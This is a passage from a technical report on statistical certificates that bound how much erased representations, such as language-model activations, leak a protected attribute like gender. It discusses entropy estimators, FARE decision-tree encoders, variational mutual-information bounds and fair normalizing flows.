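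Their estimator divides each of the K axes into M bins, counts the samples in each of the Mᴷ boxes and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, with a correction for the size of the boxes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(LK/2M) · log(Mη) + √((2/n) · log(2/δ)) · log n + log(1 + (Mᴷ − 1)/n)

Here η depends on K and L. The first term is the error from replacing the density with a histogram, and it shrinks as the bins get finer. The middle term comes from random variation between samples. The last term grows when there are too many bins for the samples to fill, so finer bins increase it. To estimate the leak, one would estimate the entropy of Z overall and within each class, then subtract.

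The last term rules this out for neural activations, even with only two bins per axis. The table gives its size for 10,000 samples.

| Dimensions | Boxes with two bins per axis | Last error term (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.14 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 6.7 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 36.7 |
| 768 | about 10²³¹ | 754.7 |

With an uncertainty of 755 bits, we cannot tell whether Z leaks 0.01 bits or 1 bit. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 bits would take more than 10²³³ samples. Even for the 50-dimensional projection of the biographies, the uncertainty is still 31 bits using all 397,340 biographies.

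Two bins per axis are too few, because in 768 dimensions the theorem requires at least 23, which makes more than 10¹⁰⁴⁵ boxes. A density that falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the 768-dimensional cube must have L of at least 1,538, and reducing the first term to 0.1 nats then takes about 100 million bins per axis.

Pichler and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept and the estimator crude, but smoothness of this kind still leaves room for hidden cells, which would limit even a better estimator. Suppose the density of Z is 1,538 times the distance to the nearest face of the cube, the gentlest density possible. Cutting every axis in half gives 2⁷⁶⁸ equally likely boxes, and a coin flip for each box decides which class gains density there. Inside the box, that class's density rises by 1,538 times the distance to the nearest wall of the box, and the other's falls by the same amount.

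Both class densities now have a Lipschitz constant of at most about 3,076, only twice the minimum. The total variation distance between them is 0.5, so the best probe is right 75% of the time and the leak is at least 0.18 bits. Yet vectors from different boxes have labels that look like fair coin flips, and the chance that even one pair among 10¹⁰⁰ samples shares a box is below 10⁻³¹. If we assume only this much smoothness, no estimator can certify a leak below 0.18 bits.

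One would also have to know L, and Pichler and colleagues stress that data cannot verify such regularity conditions. The assumption therefore has to come from how the model works. Adding Gaussian noise to the activation is one way to guarantee smoothness, because the designer then chooses how smooth the density is.

### A guarantee that depends on the best adversary

Some recent methods offer high-confidence upper bounds from samples. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level and a limit on demographic disparity, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier gives a positive answer. The method aims to keep the disparity below the limit for every classifier trained on the representation. The largest disparity over all classifiers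 is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, so the guarantee would also cap the balanced accuracy of every probe.

Luo and colleagues split the data in two. They use one half to fit the representation and then to train an adversary that predicts the group. On the other half, they measure the adversary's disparity and put a confidence interval around it. They accept the representation only if the interval stays within the limit; otherwise, the method returns no solution. Their proof assumes that the adversary is optimal, and they say that in practice they approximate it by training.

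On the hidden cells, the upper limit depends entirely on this assumption. A trained adversary would guess at random and show a disparity near 0. With 5,000 test examples from each group, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Luo and colleagues allow, adds a margin of 0.038 at 95% confidence. The test would typically report an upper limit of about 0.05 when the true worst case is 1. The confidence interval is correct for the tested adversary but doesn't cover other adversaries.

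Luo and colleagues report that their method kept unfairness within the limit across several downstream models and tasks on three real datasets. Six earlier methods either failed to do this reliably or lost more accuracy. This is good evidence about the kinds of classifiers they tried. They also considered replacing the adversary with theoretical upper bounds on disparity, which would remove the assumption, but found these bounds typically too loose to be practical.

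### Would a trained network hide a concept like this?

An obvious objection is that no real network produces a trillion tiny cells with arbitrary labels. Networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, and gender shows up in biographies through broad patterns of wording and topic. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters also could not have memorised the rival's labels, because an arbitrary list of 10¹² labels takes about nine times as much space as the model's weights.

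These are good reasons to expect that ordinary erased activations contain nothing so extreme. But a short rule can produce labels that look arbitrary, as encryption does, so the storage argument rules out only truly random lists. Training against a probe also encourages hidden structure, since an encoder can defeat the probe by rearranging the concept, as with the two signs, and stronger probes require more complicated rearrangements. The dependence that Simai and colleagues detected only with larger samples is a much milder example of structure that small samples miss.

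Something like hidden cells also arises in an ordinary situation, when the population is exactly the 397,340 people whose biographies De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. If different texts get different vectors, each vector belongs to one person, who has one recorded gender. Z then determines C however thoroughly erasure has scrambled the general patterns, and the leak is the full 0.996 bits. The biographies and their pronouns already provide the table of labels. A buyer who has the original texts and the erasure function can compute every vector and look up whom a given one belongs to.

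Whether this matters depends on the use. A résumé screener that learned from other people's data has no such table, so the lookup cannot bias its decisions, but a buyer who wants to identify people can use the lookup to do so. Treating the biographies as a sample from a much larger population of possible texts removes the exact lookup, but that is a modelling choice the data cannot confirm.

The objection can also be turned into mathematics by asking which encoders allow hidden structure at all. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study the same worst-case disparity as Luo and colleagues. They point out that a data owner cannot control the population but does control the encoder. For a deterministic encoder, they prove that the worst-case error of any auditor with n samples is at least

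(1 − 1/I_χ²)ⁿ

I_χ² is the chi-squared mutual information between X and Z, which averages the squared relative difference between p(z|x) and p(z). If Z takes M equally likely values, I_χ² equals M − 1. For a trillion values and 10,000 samples, the auditor's error is therefore at least 0.99999999 out of a maximum of 1. The chance that a new vector lands in a cell that contains none of the samples is also 0.99999999.

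Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that for any one-to-one encoder, there is a population with the largest possible disparity in which no auditor detects any disparity. Knowing the encoder exactly doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the inputs the encoder might receive. Conversely, they show that if I_χ² is finite for every population, the auditor's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that adding Gaussian noise to a bounded representation is enough to achieve this.

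Their theorem shows what is possible, so we cannot infer from it how often trained networks come close to the worst case. Someone who finds hidden cells implausible can reasonably rely on strong probes if they state that belief as an assumption. To turn the assumption into a certificate, they would have to specify exactly which distributions it excludes, and the 768-dimensional example shows that excluding sharp changes is not enough. Restricting the representation itself is more promising, because the designer can check how many values Z can take or how much noise the encoder adds without knowing anything about the population.

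## What if the representation can take only finitely many values?

If an encoder can output only 64 different vectors, samples alone can give a valid and useful upper bound on the leak for any population of inputs. The hidden-cell argument does not apply here because it needs far more cells than samples. With 50,000 samples from each class, each output appears about 780 times per class on average, so the auditor can count how often each output occurs with each label.

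### Checking every probe at once

A probe for a two-valued concept answers 1 when Z falls in some set E of values. If Z has k possible values, there are only 2ᵏ such sets, so the auditor can bound the sampling error for all probes at once.

Let P be the true distribution of Z in one class and P̂ the frequencies observed in n independent samples. For one fixed set E, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(P̂(E) − P(E) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

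The total variation distance between P̂ and P is the largest such excess over all sets. The empty set and the full set can never show an excess, so adding up the other 2ᵏ − 2 gives

P(TV(P̂,P) ≥ t) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) e^(−2nt²)

Textbooks usually state this bound for the L1 distance, Σ|P̂(z) − P(z)|, which is twice the total variation distance. With ε = 2t, the right-hand side becomes (2ᵏ − 2) e^(−nε²/2), which gives the L1 concentration inequality of Weissman and colleagues.

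The auditor wants the distance between the two classes, P₀ and P₁. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the measured distance plus the sampling error in each class. For 99% confidence overall, each class gets a failure probability of 0.005. With k = 64 and n = 50,000,

ε = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)/0.005)) = √(0.00004 · 49.66) = 0.0446

Each class contributes ε/2 to the total variation distance (TV), so the auditor adds 0.0446 to the measured value. The best balanced accuracy is ½(1 + TV), so this adds 2.2 percentage points to the accuracy cap.

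Even after perfect erasure, the measured distance is almost never zero, because two random samples almost never have exactly the same frequencies. With 64 equally likely outputs, it would be about 0.020. The auditor could then certify that the true distance is at most 0.065 and that no probe's accuracy exceeds 53.2%.

### A smaller margin

The L1 margin is larger than necessary because the measured distance tends to overestimate the true distance. Let E be the set that maximizes P₁(E) − P₀(E). The measured distance is at least P̂₁(E) − P̂₀(E), which averages to TV(P₀,P₁) over samples. The margin therefore only has to cover how far the measured distance might fall below its average.

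McDiarmid's inequality limits that chance for any function of independent samples that barely changes when one sample does. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) applies it to the L1 error of observed frequencies. Here, replacing one sample moves the measured distance by at most 1/n, so

P(TV(P₀,P₁) ≥ measured TV + t) ≤ e^(−nt²)

At 99% confidence, t = √(ln 100 / 50,000) = 0.0096, which does not depend on k. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for continuous Z, because when there are far more cells than samples, nearly every observed output occurs in only one class, and the measured distance itself is close to 1.

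The table shows what an auditor would typically certify after perfect erasure, with equally likely outputs and 50,000 samples per class.

| Possible outputs | Measured TV | L1 margin | Accuracy cap, L1 margin | Accuracy cap, McDiarmid margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 62.5% | 54.5% |
| 16,384 | 0.316 | 0.674 | 99.5% | 66.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.952 | over 1 | 100% | 98.1% |

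Both margins assume that the designer fixed the encoder before drawing the audit samples. If the auditor tries 100 encoders on the same samples and releases the one that looks best, the 1% failure probability has to cover all 100, which raises the McDiarmid margin to 0.0136.

### Confidence intervals in bits

A bound on total variation converts directly into bits:

I(Z;C) ≤ H(C) · TV(P₀,P₁)

This holds because Z can be drawn in two stages. First, a coin independent of C lands heads with probability TV(P₀,P₁). On tails, Z is drawn from the part that the two class distributions share, so it reveals nothing about C. On heads, Z is drawn from the rest of its label's distribution and reveals at most H(C). On average, Z therefore reveals at most TV(P₀,P₁)·H(C). Since C is binary, H(C) is at most 1 bit, so the 64-output encoder with a certified distance of 0.030 leaks at most 0.030 bits.

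The published intervals bound the mutual information itself and come out much wider. In *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, Stefani and colleagues apply the L1 inequality to the joint distribution of the two variables, which has 2k cells for a two-valued concept. They then bound how far the three entropies in I(Z;C) = H(Z) + H(C) − H(Z,C) can each move. The estimate is off by at most

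(ε/2) · log[(2k − 1)(k − 1)] + 3h(ε/2)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. For k = 64, 100,000 samples in total and 99% confidence, this is 0.73 bits on either side, for a concept that can leak at most 1 bit. Below about 48,600 samples the margin exceeds 1 bit and the interval is trivial. A margin of 0.01 bits would take about 1.4 billion samples.

The simple interval is wider than necessary partly because it treats the three entropies as if each could take its worst value independently. A sharper version uses the most extreme entropies among distributions close to the observed frequencies. For the noisy copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. With 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, the simple interval runs from 0.382 to 0.685 bits and the sharper one from 0.516 to 0.551.

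In a second example, the true mutual information is 0.105 bits, and the sharper interval widens to between 0.053 and 0.157, even though the best achievable interval, estimated by simulation, gets narrower. The method therefore loses precision when mutual information is low, which is the case that matters for erasure. I would certify total variation first, then convert the result to a bound on mutual information.

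### FARE: an encoder built from a decision tree

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a complete method for learning fair representations. Its certificate bounds the demographic disparity of any classifier trained on Z, which is equivalent to bounding the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z.

The encoder is a decision tree with at most k leaves. Each person ends up in one leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same vector, made from the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. An ordinary tree picks splits that separate the task labels. This one minimises

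(1 − γ) · Gini(task) + γ · (0.5 − Gini(group))

Gini is 2p(1 − p) for a share p, so it is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when everyone is alike. The first term favours leaves in which people share a task label, and the second favours leaves with both groups in equal numbers. γ sets their relative weight.

The certificate starts from the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary. In leaf i, which holds a share p(zᵢ) of the population, the adversary guesses whichever group is more likely there after correcting for group size. With q(s) for the overall share of group s and qᵢ(s) for its share in the leaf, the balanced accuracy is

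Σ p(zᵢ) · max( qᵢ(0)/2q(0), qᵢ(1)/2q(1) )

Jovanović and colleagues bound this sum in three steps, with a total failure probability of 5%:

1. They bound the overall group shares q(s) on the training set, using Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for proportions. This step gets 0.5% of the failure probability. Reusing the training data is safe because these shares don't depend on the tree.
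2. They bound the group shares inside every leaf on validation data that played no part in building the tree. The leaves share 4%.
3. They bound the weighted sum on the test set with Hoeffding's inequality, using the last 0.5%.

The procedure assumes independent samples and nothing else about the population or the downstream classifier. It works for any encoder with finitely many outputs.

They tested it on two sets of US census records, one for California (165,546 training examples) and one for the whole country (1,429,070). In both, the protected attribute is sex and the task is to predict whether income is above $50,000. A third dataset, Health, has 174,732 training examples. Its protected attribute is whether a person is over or under 60, and the task is to predict an index of other illnesses.

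On Health, one representation gave 79.3% task accuracy, a measured disparity of 26.2% and a certified limit of 39.1%. Looseness in the certificate accounts for at most part of the gap between the last two figures, because the 26.2% comes from a classifier trained to predict illness, while the certificate covers even the most unfair classifier possible. The researchers then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to maximize disparity, and all stayed below 39.1%. In this report's terms, no probe for age group can exceed 69.6% balanced accuracy, and the representation leaks at most 0.39 bits about age group.

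Another experiment varied the limit on the number of leaves. The last column converts the certified disparity into a cap on probes.

| Setting | Leaves (at most) | Task accuracy | Measured disparity | Certified disparity | Probe accuracy cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (γ = 0.999) | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 51% |
| Fair | 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 52% |
| Fair | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 54% |
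| Accurate (γ = 0.3) | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 | 57% |
| Accurate | 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 | 58% |
| Accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 | 65% |

More leaves improve performance on the task but loosen the certificate. The certificate for the accurate setting is looser than it had to be, because that setting kept only 10% of the training data for validation, compared with 50% in the fair setting, and allowed leaves with as few as 10 people.

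The most accurate FARE representations came within 1.5 percentage points of a classifier trained on the raw data. The accuracy loss was larger on tasks the tree was not built for. On five other Health tasks, with measured disparity held to 0.20, classifiers on FARE representations were 0.5 to 5.6 points less accurate than the best competing method, and the certified limits ranged from 0.48 to 0.73.

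### After FARE

Luo and colleagues compared their 2025 method with FARE. FARE reliably kept disparity below the target on all three datasets, which most of the other methods they tried didn't. But its certificates were often several times larger than the target, and it sometimes gave the same certificate for several different targets. Their own method tended to predict better, especially when the target was strict, but its tighter limits depend on having found the best adversary, an assumption FARE doesn't need. I think FARE's looser certificates are more useful to a data distributor who can't foresee the attacker.

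*Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) proves that a tree satisfies statistical parity if every split is independent of the protected attribute among the people who reach it. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of taking each branch on the way, so if none of these depends on the group, neither does the product. Releasing the leaf would then erase the attribute perfectly. But the independence has to hold in the population, so an auditor with a sample still needs a certificate like FARE's.

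### What perfect erasure can keep

One can also calculate how much information survives perfect erasure when the sets are finite. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that X and Z have finitely many values and that each value of X occurs under only one label, so X determines C completely. Their example is a vocabulary of word vectors, which is finite because English has finitely many words.

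A constant output erases C perfectly but keeps nothing about X. When X has more possible values than C, perfect erasure can keep some information about X. In that case there are numbers g(x), not all zero, that average to zero within each label, because this condition gives one equation per label and one unknown per value of X. We can then release a single random bit that is 1 with probability ½ + ηg(x), for a small η. Under every label the bit is 1 half the time, so it reveals nothing about C, but it still depends on x. If X has too few values for this argument, the output can still keep information about X while revealing nothing about C when the smallest principal inertia component, a measure of correlation between X and C, is zero.

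One bit of this kind may carry very little information. Z keeps the full H(X|C) only if Z and C together determine X, so that the map is one-to-one within each label. Erasing the label then requires the values of X under each label to have the same list of conditional probabilities, possibly in a different order. Suppose x₁ and x₂ occur under label 0 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and x₃ and x₄ occur under label 1 with the same probabilities. Sending x₁ and x₃ to z₁, and x₂ and x₄ to z₂, erases the label and keeps 0.88 bits, the maximum.

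If x₃ and x₄ instead have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the erasure function needs randomness. It can send x₄ to z₁ a quarter of the time, so that z₁ again has probability 0.7 under label 1. If the labels are equally common, the function keeps 0.72 bits of information about X, while H(X|C) is 0.93 bits. Chowdhury and colleagues choose such random maps by looking for the joint distribution with the lowest entropy. Finding the optimum is computationally hard, but a greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of it.

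This requires the exact distribution of X under each label. If x₃ has probability 0.6 but the designer believes it is 0.7, and so uses the first map, a probe can reach 55% accuracy and Z leaks 0.008 bits. Chowdhury and colleagues used kernel density estimates of the distributions for real embeddings, including OpenAI embeddings with 3,072 dimensions. They then measured the remaining leak with trained classifiers and found it was lower than for competing methods. That is evidence of good erasure but not a certificate, because the theorem's guarantee does not cover estimated distributions. If the erased output had few enough values, an auditor could still certify it by counting.

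### What quantising an activation costs

Neural activations aren't limited to 64 values, so someone has to quantise them by dividing the space into cells and releasing only the cell each activation falls in. Rounding each coordinate is not enough, because a 768-dimensional vector rounded to one bit per coordinate still has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible values. Certifying each coordinate separately doesn't help either, because coordinates can reveal the concept together even when none does alone, as with the two signs.

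Using few cells limits how much information Z can hold about the input, to at most 6 bits with 64 cells. This need not reduce accuracy on a single yes-or-no task that is known in advance. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves that for any classifier, there is a two-valued representation that allows at least the same accuracy with no more disparity. The classifier's own output is one such representation. But concept erasure usually aims to keep the vector useful for tasks not yet specified, and 6 bits is very little for that. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) studies the general trade-off and gives upper and lower bounds on the task information that a representation can keep under perfect parity and a limited number of bits.

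The choice of cells also matters. Jovanović and colleagues tried k-means clustering, which groups similar inputs without regard to fairness, with 2 to 500 clusters. The same procedure certified these encoders, but both the measured and the certified disparity were much worse than for the fair trees. Their experiments used tables with named columns, where a tree can split directly on age or occupation. A coordinate of a language model's activation seldom has a meaning that clear, so I expect a tree to lose more information there.

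The certificate also covers only the released cell. The original vector may leak more, so an upper bound on the cell's leak gives no upper bound on the vector's leak. If Z is the pair of signs and the quantiser keeps only the first, the auditor can correctly certify a leak near zero while the pair still reveals C completely. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* notes the same limit for continuous variables, where quantising yields only the lower end of the interval. If a distributor certifies the cells but also ships the original vectors to customers who want more accuracy, the certificate does not bound the leak to those customers.

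## How does a known encoder density give an upper bound?

A designer can keep Z continuous, rather than cutting the space into cells, and add random noise, for example Z = μ(X) + σ·noise, where μ is the erasure function and the noise is standard normal. Because the designer chose the noise, the designer knows the exact density of the released vector, p(z|x), for any given biography x. This density is enough to bound I(Z;X), the information that Z holds about the whole input, from above. I(Z;C) is no larger than I(Z;X) because of the chain C → X → Z.

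### Replacing the density nobody knows

I(Z;X) is the average of log [p(z|x) / p(z)]. The numerator is the encoder density. The denominator is the average of p(z|x) over every biography in the population, and nobody knows it. So we pick any density r(z) that we can compute, and multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

I(Z;X) = E[log (p(Z|X) / r(Z))] − E[log (p(Z) / r(Z))]

The last term is the KL divergence D(p(z)‖r(z)), which is never negative. Dropping it can only raise the right-hand side:

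I(Z;X) ≤ E[D(p(z|X) ‖ r(z))]

This is the variational upper bound, which Poole and colleagues trace to the same 2003 work by Barber and Agakov that gave the probe bound. Both proofs replace an unknown density with an approximation, which introduces an error of known sign. A poor q lowers the probe's estimate because q replaces a numerator, whereas a poor r raises the estimate here because r replaces a denominator. The upper bound holds for any r that integrates to 1, though a poor choice makes it loose.

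Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used this bound to train image classifiers that keep little information about their input. Their encoder is a neural network that outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for each image, and Z is drawn from that Gaussian. They fixed r as a standard normal distribution.

With Gaussians on both sides, the divergence has a closed form. If the encoder adds noise of variance σ² to each of d coordinates, and r is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance s² in each coordinate, then for an input x

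D(p(z|x)‖r) = (d/2)·[ln(s²/σ²) + σ²/s² − 1] + ‖μ(x)‖²/(2s²) nats

When s = σ, the divergence reduces to ‖μ(x)‖²/(2σ²). For a standard normal r, *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) rewrites the average divergence, up to constants, as half the mean squared length of Z minus the entropy of Z given X. With fixed noise, that entropy is constant, so the bound depends on the data only through the mean squared length of the released vectors. The noise is necessary because, for a fixed s, the logarithm in the closed form makes the bound go to infinity as σ goes to zero.

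### A label plus Gaussian noise

Let C be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let Z be C plus standard normal noise. The encoder's only input is the label, so X = C and I(Z;X) = I(Z;C). Numerical integration gives a true value of 0.486 bits for this mutual information. The table shows the upper bound for four choices of r, where N(0, v) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v.

| r | Upper bound (bits) | Excess over the truth |
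|---|---|---|
| The true density of Z | 0.486 | 0 |
| N(0, 2) | 0.500 | 0.014 |
| N(0, 1) | 0.721 | 0.235 |
| N(0, 100) | 2.615 | 2.129 |

N(0, 2) gives the tightest bound of any Gaussian here because it has the same mean and variance as Z. By Fano's inequality, its bound of 0.500 bits limits any probe's accuracy to at most 89.0%. The best probe, which outputs the sign of Z, is right 84.1% of the time. N(0, 1) gives a looser accuracy limit of 95.2%, and the bound from N(0, 100) is useless because it exceeds the 1 bit of entropy in C.

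Such errors add up across coordinates. The wrong variance of N(0, 1) accounts for 0.221 of the 0.235 bits lost. If all 768 coordinates of an activation had variance 2, a standard normal r would add 170 bits to the bound on top of the true mutual information. Cheng and colleagues criticise the fixed standard normal for this kind of bias, and add that learning a good r in high dimensions is a hard density estimation problem.

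### Other samples in place of r

Since p(z) is an average of p(z|x) over inputs, one can approximate it by averaging over a batch. Draw K inputs and release one noisy vector for each. For the vector zᵢ, let rᵢ be the average encoder density over the other K − 1 inputs:

rᵢ(z) = (1/(K−1)) Σ p(z|xⱼ), over all j other than i

This is a proper density that doesn't depend on xᵢ, so the proof above applies. The leave-one-out bound is the average of log [p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / rᵢ(zᵢ)] over the batch. Its expected value is at least I(Z;X), and it needs no training.

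If the average in the denominator also includes xᵢ, the same formula gives a lower bound. Suppose someone picks one of the K inputs at random and releases a noisy vector for it. The formula then measures how much the vector reveals about which input was picked, given the list of K inputs. This can't exceed what the vector reveals about the list and the choice together, which equals I(Z;X) because the vector depends only on the chosen input. It also can't exceed log K. So I(Z;X) lies between the two expected values, as Poole and colleagues point out, and neither bound needs a learned distribution.

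For the label plus noise, whose true information is 0.486 bits, the expected values are:

| Batch size K | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.243 | 1.443 |
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.538 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.490 |

Convergence is this quick because there are only two inputs, so even a small batch covers the population. Activations of different biographies may be far apart relative to the noise. If the nearest other input in the batch is 20 noise standard deviations away, a single term can add hundreds of bits to the upper bound, while the lower bound stays at log K or less. Poole and colleagues found that the leave-one-out bound has large bias and variance when the batch is too small, and Cheng and colleagues report that it was numerically unstable when they used it to minimise information.

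The sandwich also relies on the exact encoder density. *CLOOB* (2021), which calls the leave-one-out bound InfoLOOB, has to add an explicit assumption to derive the bound with a variational distribution. The contrastive log-ratio bound has a similar problem when its conditional density is learned.

### Two densities that are easy to confuse

If we knew p(z|c), the density of Z among all inputs with label c, we could bound the leak directly, without using X. The same proof would give I(Z;C) ≤ E[D(p(z|C)‖r(z))]. The bound in the two-point example was of this kind because each label has only one input.

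For the biographies, p(z|c) is the average of p(z|x) over all the women's biographies in the population, or all the men's. The designer knows the noise, and so knows the density p(z|x) of the vector for any one text. But the designer doesn't know which texts the population contains, or how often each occurs, and so can't compute p(z|c).

An auditor might fit a model q(z|c) to the labelled vectors and use it in the formula. Li (2026), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*, derives exactly what this does to the estimate. In the notation used here, once the densities are fitted, the expected error of the estimate is

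D(p(z)‖q(z)) − E[D(p(z|C)‖q(z|C))]

The first term comes from the model of the marginal density and raises the estimate, while the second comes from the model of the class densities and lowers it. The sign of the total is known only if the class densities are exact, because the second term is then zero.

In the two-point example, suppose a model places the class centres at ±½ when they are at ±1, and the auditor uses N(0, 2) for the marginal. The marginal error adds 0.014 bits to the true value of 0.486, and the class error subtracts 0.180. The resulting estimate of 0.320 bits is too low, even though its formula has the same form as an upper bound.

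### What the detour through X costs

To avoid p(z|c), the auditor bounds I(Z;X), and the price is easy to state. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, relate the leak to I(Z;X). The information that Z holds about C and X together splits in two ways, as in the proof of the data processing inequality:

I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;C|X)

The last term is zero because the encoder takes only X as input. So I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X), and the gap between them is I(Z;X|C), the information that Z holds about the input beyond its label. This includes the useful content that erasure is supposed to preserve, such as a person's occupation, so the bound gets looser as Z keeps more of it.

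Let X consist of C and two unrelated random signs, and let Z contain all three, each with its own standard normal noise. Only the coordinate for C carries information about C, so I(Z;C) is still 0.486 bits. But I(Z;X) is three times as large, 1.458 bits, which exceeds the maximum possible leak of 1 bit. Dropping the coordinate for C reduces the true leak to zero, but I(Z;X) is still 0.972 bits.

Certifying I(Z;C) ≤ 0.01 bits this way requires Z to contain at most 0.01 bits about the entire biography, although the occupation alone can have up to 4.81 bits of entropy.

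Alemi and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and got their best results when the upper bound on I(Z;X) was between roughly 10 and 100 bits. Errors rose steeply once Z held less than 3.3 bits, the amount needed to tell ten digits apart. A representation with 10 bits of information about the image could contain all the information about a yes-or-no concept or none of it, and the bound would be the same.

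One could subtract the useful content, I(Z;X|C), from an upper bound on I(Z;X). Drawing all K inputs from people with the same label turns the batch lower bound into a lower bound on I(Z;X|C), and subtracting it gives a valid upper bound on the leak, on average. But this lower bound can't exceed log K. If Z holds 20 bits about the biography beyond gender, certifying a leak below 1 bit takes more than 524,288 inputs from each class, and the dataset has only 397,340 biographies in total. Some fairness objectives estimate the useful content with a learned decoder, which leaves an unknown constant in the bound. The constant doesn't affect training, but without its value the bound can't serve as a certificate.

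### Fair Normalizing Flows

Another way to handle the unknown class densities is to model the inputs. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) assume that the density of X in each group, p(x|c), is known or has been estimated. They use an encoder that allows the density of Z in each group to be computed exactly from p(x|c).

The encoder consists of two normalizing flows, one for each group. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network designed to make it easy to compute how much it stretches or shrinks space at any point. To find the density of Z at a point z for group c, one runs group c's flow backwards to the only input that could have produced z, looks up the density of that input, and corrects for the stretching. This calculation becomes intractable when an ordinary network sends many inputs to the same z.

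Knowing both class densities gives the best possible probe, which guesses the group whose density at z is higher. Balunović and colleagues estimate how often this probe predicts "group 1" in each group. The difference between these two rates is the total variation distance between the groups, which gives the accuracy cap. Training reduces a smoother substitute for this distance, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

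For categorical data, the method skips training and matches inputs by rank. The most common combination of attributes among women gets the same code as the most common one among men, the second most common combinations also share a code, and so on. No other one-to-one encoding gives a smaller total variation distance between the two groups' codes.

Because each group has its own flow, the encoder needs the group label for each new person, so a company that doesn't know an applicant's gender couldn't use it. Z also depends on C directly, not only through X, so C → X → Z is no longer a Markov chain and the data processing inequality no longer limits the information Z carries about C to what X contained. The certificate still holds because it compares the two output densities directly.

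Balunović and colleagues compared their method with three adversarially trained encoders on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the concept to erase is sex. The stronger attacks used either larger networks or simple preprocessing of the vectors.

| Encoder | Task accuracy | Attack of the kind used in training | Stronger attack | Certified cap |
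|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

With MaxEnt-ARL, the concept seemed perfectly erased when tested against the adversaries used in training, but simple preprocessing brought attack accuracy back to 85%. The flows lost less than two points of task accuracy, and the best attack's accuracy stayed just below the upper bound.

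But the cap of 61.12% holds for the estimated densities and may not hold for the true ones. Suppose the true groups are Gaussians with variance 1 centred at −¼ and +¼, but an inaccurate model describes both as N(0, 1). If the encoders leave X unchanged, the certificate computed from this model is that no probe can exceed 50% accuracy, yet the sign of Z identifies the group 59.9% of the time.

Balunović and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of such errors. Since invertible maps preserve total variation distance, the true distance between the groups is at most the certified distance plus, for each group, the distance between its modeled and true densities. In the example, each model is off by about 0.099. Adding the two errors to the certified distance of 0 gives a bound of 0.199, just above the true distance of 0.197.

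To use this theorem, an auditor needs an upper limit on the model's error, which samples alone can't provide because hidden cells defeat that estimate too. The researchers acknowledge that the exact constants are often intractable. They checked the caps against trained attackers instead, which is reassuring but again gives only a lower bound. Their data are also much simpler than a language model's activations. They used tables with a modest number of columns and dropped uninformative features to make density estimation easier. They describe the effects of poor density estimates as largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data, and suggest that regulators could create a framework for producing trusted estimates.

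Sampling adds a further error, which is easy to control. To measure the distance to within 0.02 at 95% confidence, their formula requires about 21,850 draws per group. If the draws come from the density model, the result is a certificate about the model. If they come from real people, the result measures how well the probe that is optimal under the model does on the true population, and a better probe may exist.

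### On average, or with high confidence

The variational and leave-one-out bounds hold for averages over the whole population. An auditor with a finite sample can only estimate them, and an estimate can fall below the true mutual information.

In the two-point example, the leave-one-out estimate from a single batch can fall below the true mutual information of 0.486 bits, even though its expected value is an upper bound. With batches of two, both inputs have the same label half the time. The two encoder densities are then identical, so every log ratio is zero and the estimate is exactly 0 bits. The other batches give estimates high enough to bring the expected value to 1.443 bits. With batches of 100, the estimate has a mean of 0.490 bits and a standard deviation of about 0.08 bits, so it falls below the true value nearly half the time.

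An upper bound can serve as a certificate only if it is too low in at most, say, 1% of audits. The closed-form divergence averages over the noise exactly, so the only remaining sampling error comes from variation between inputs. With r = N(0, σ²) in every coordinate, the divergence for input x is ‖μ(x)‖²/(2σ²), so the auditor has to bound the population mean of ‖μ(x)‖².

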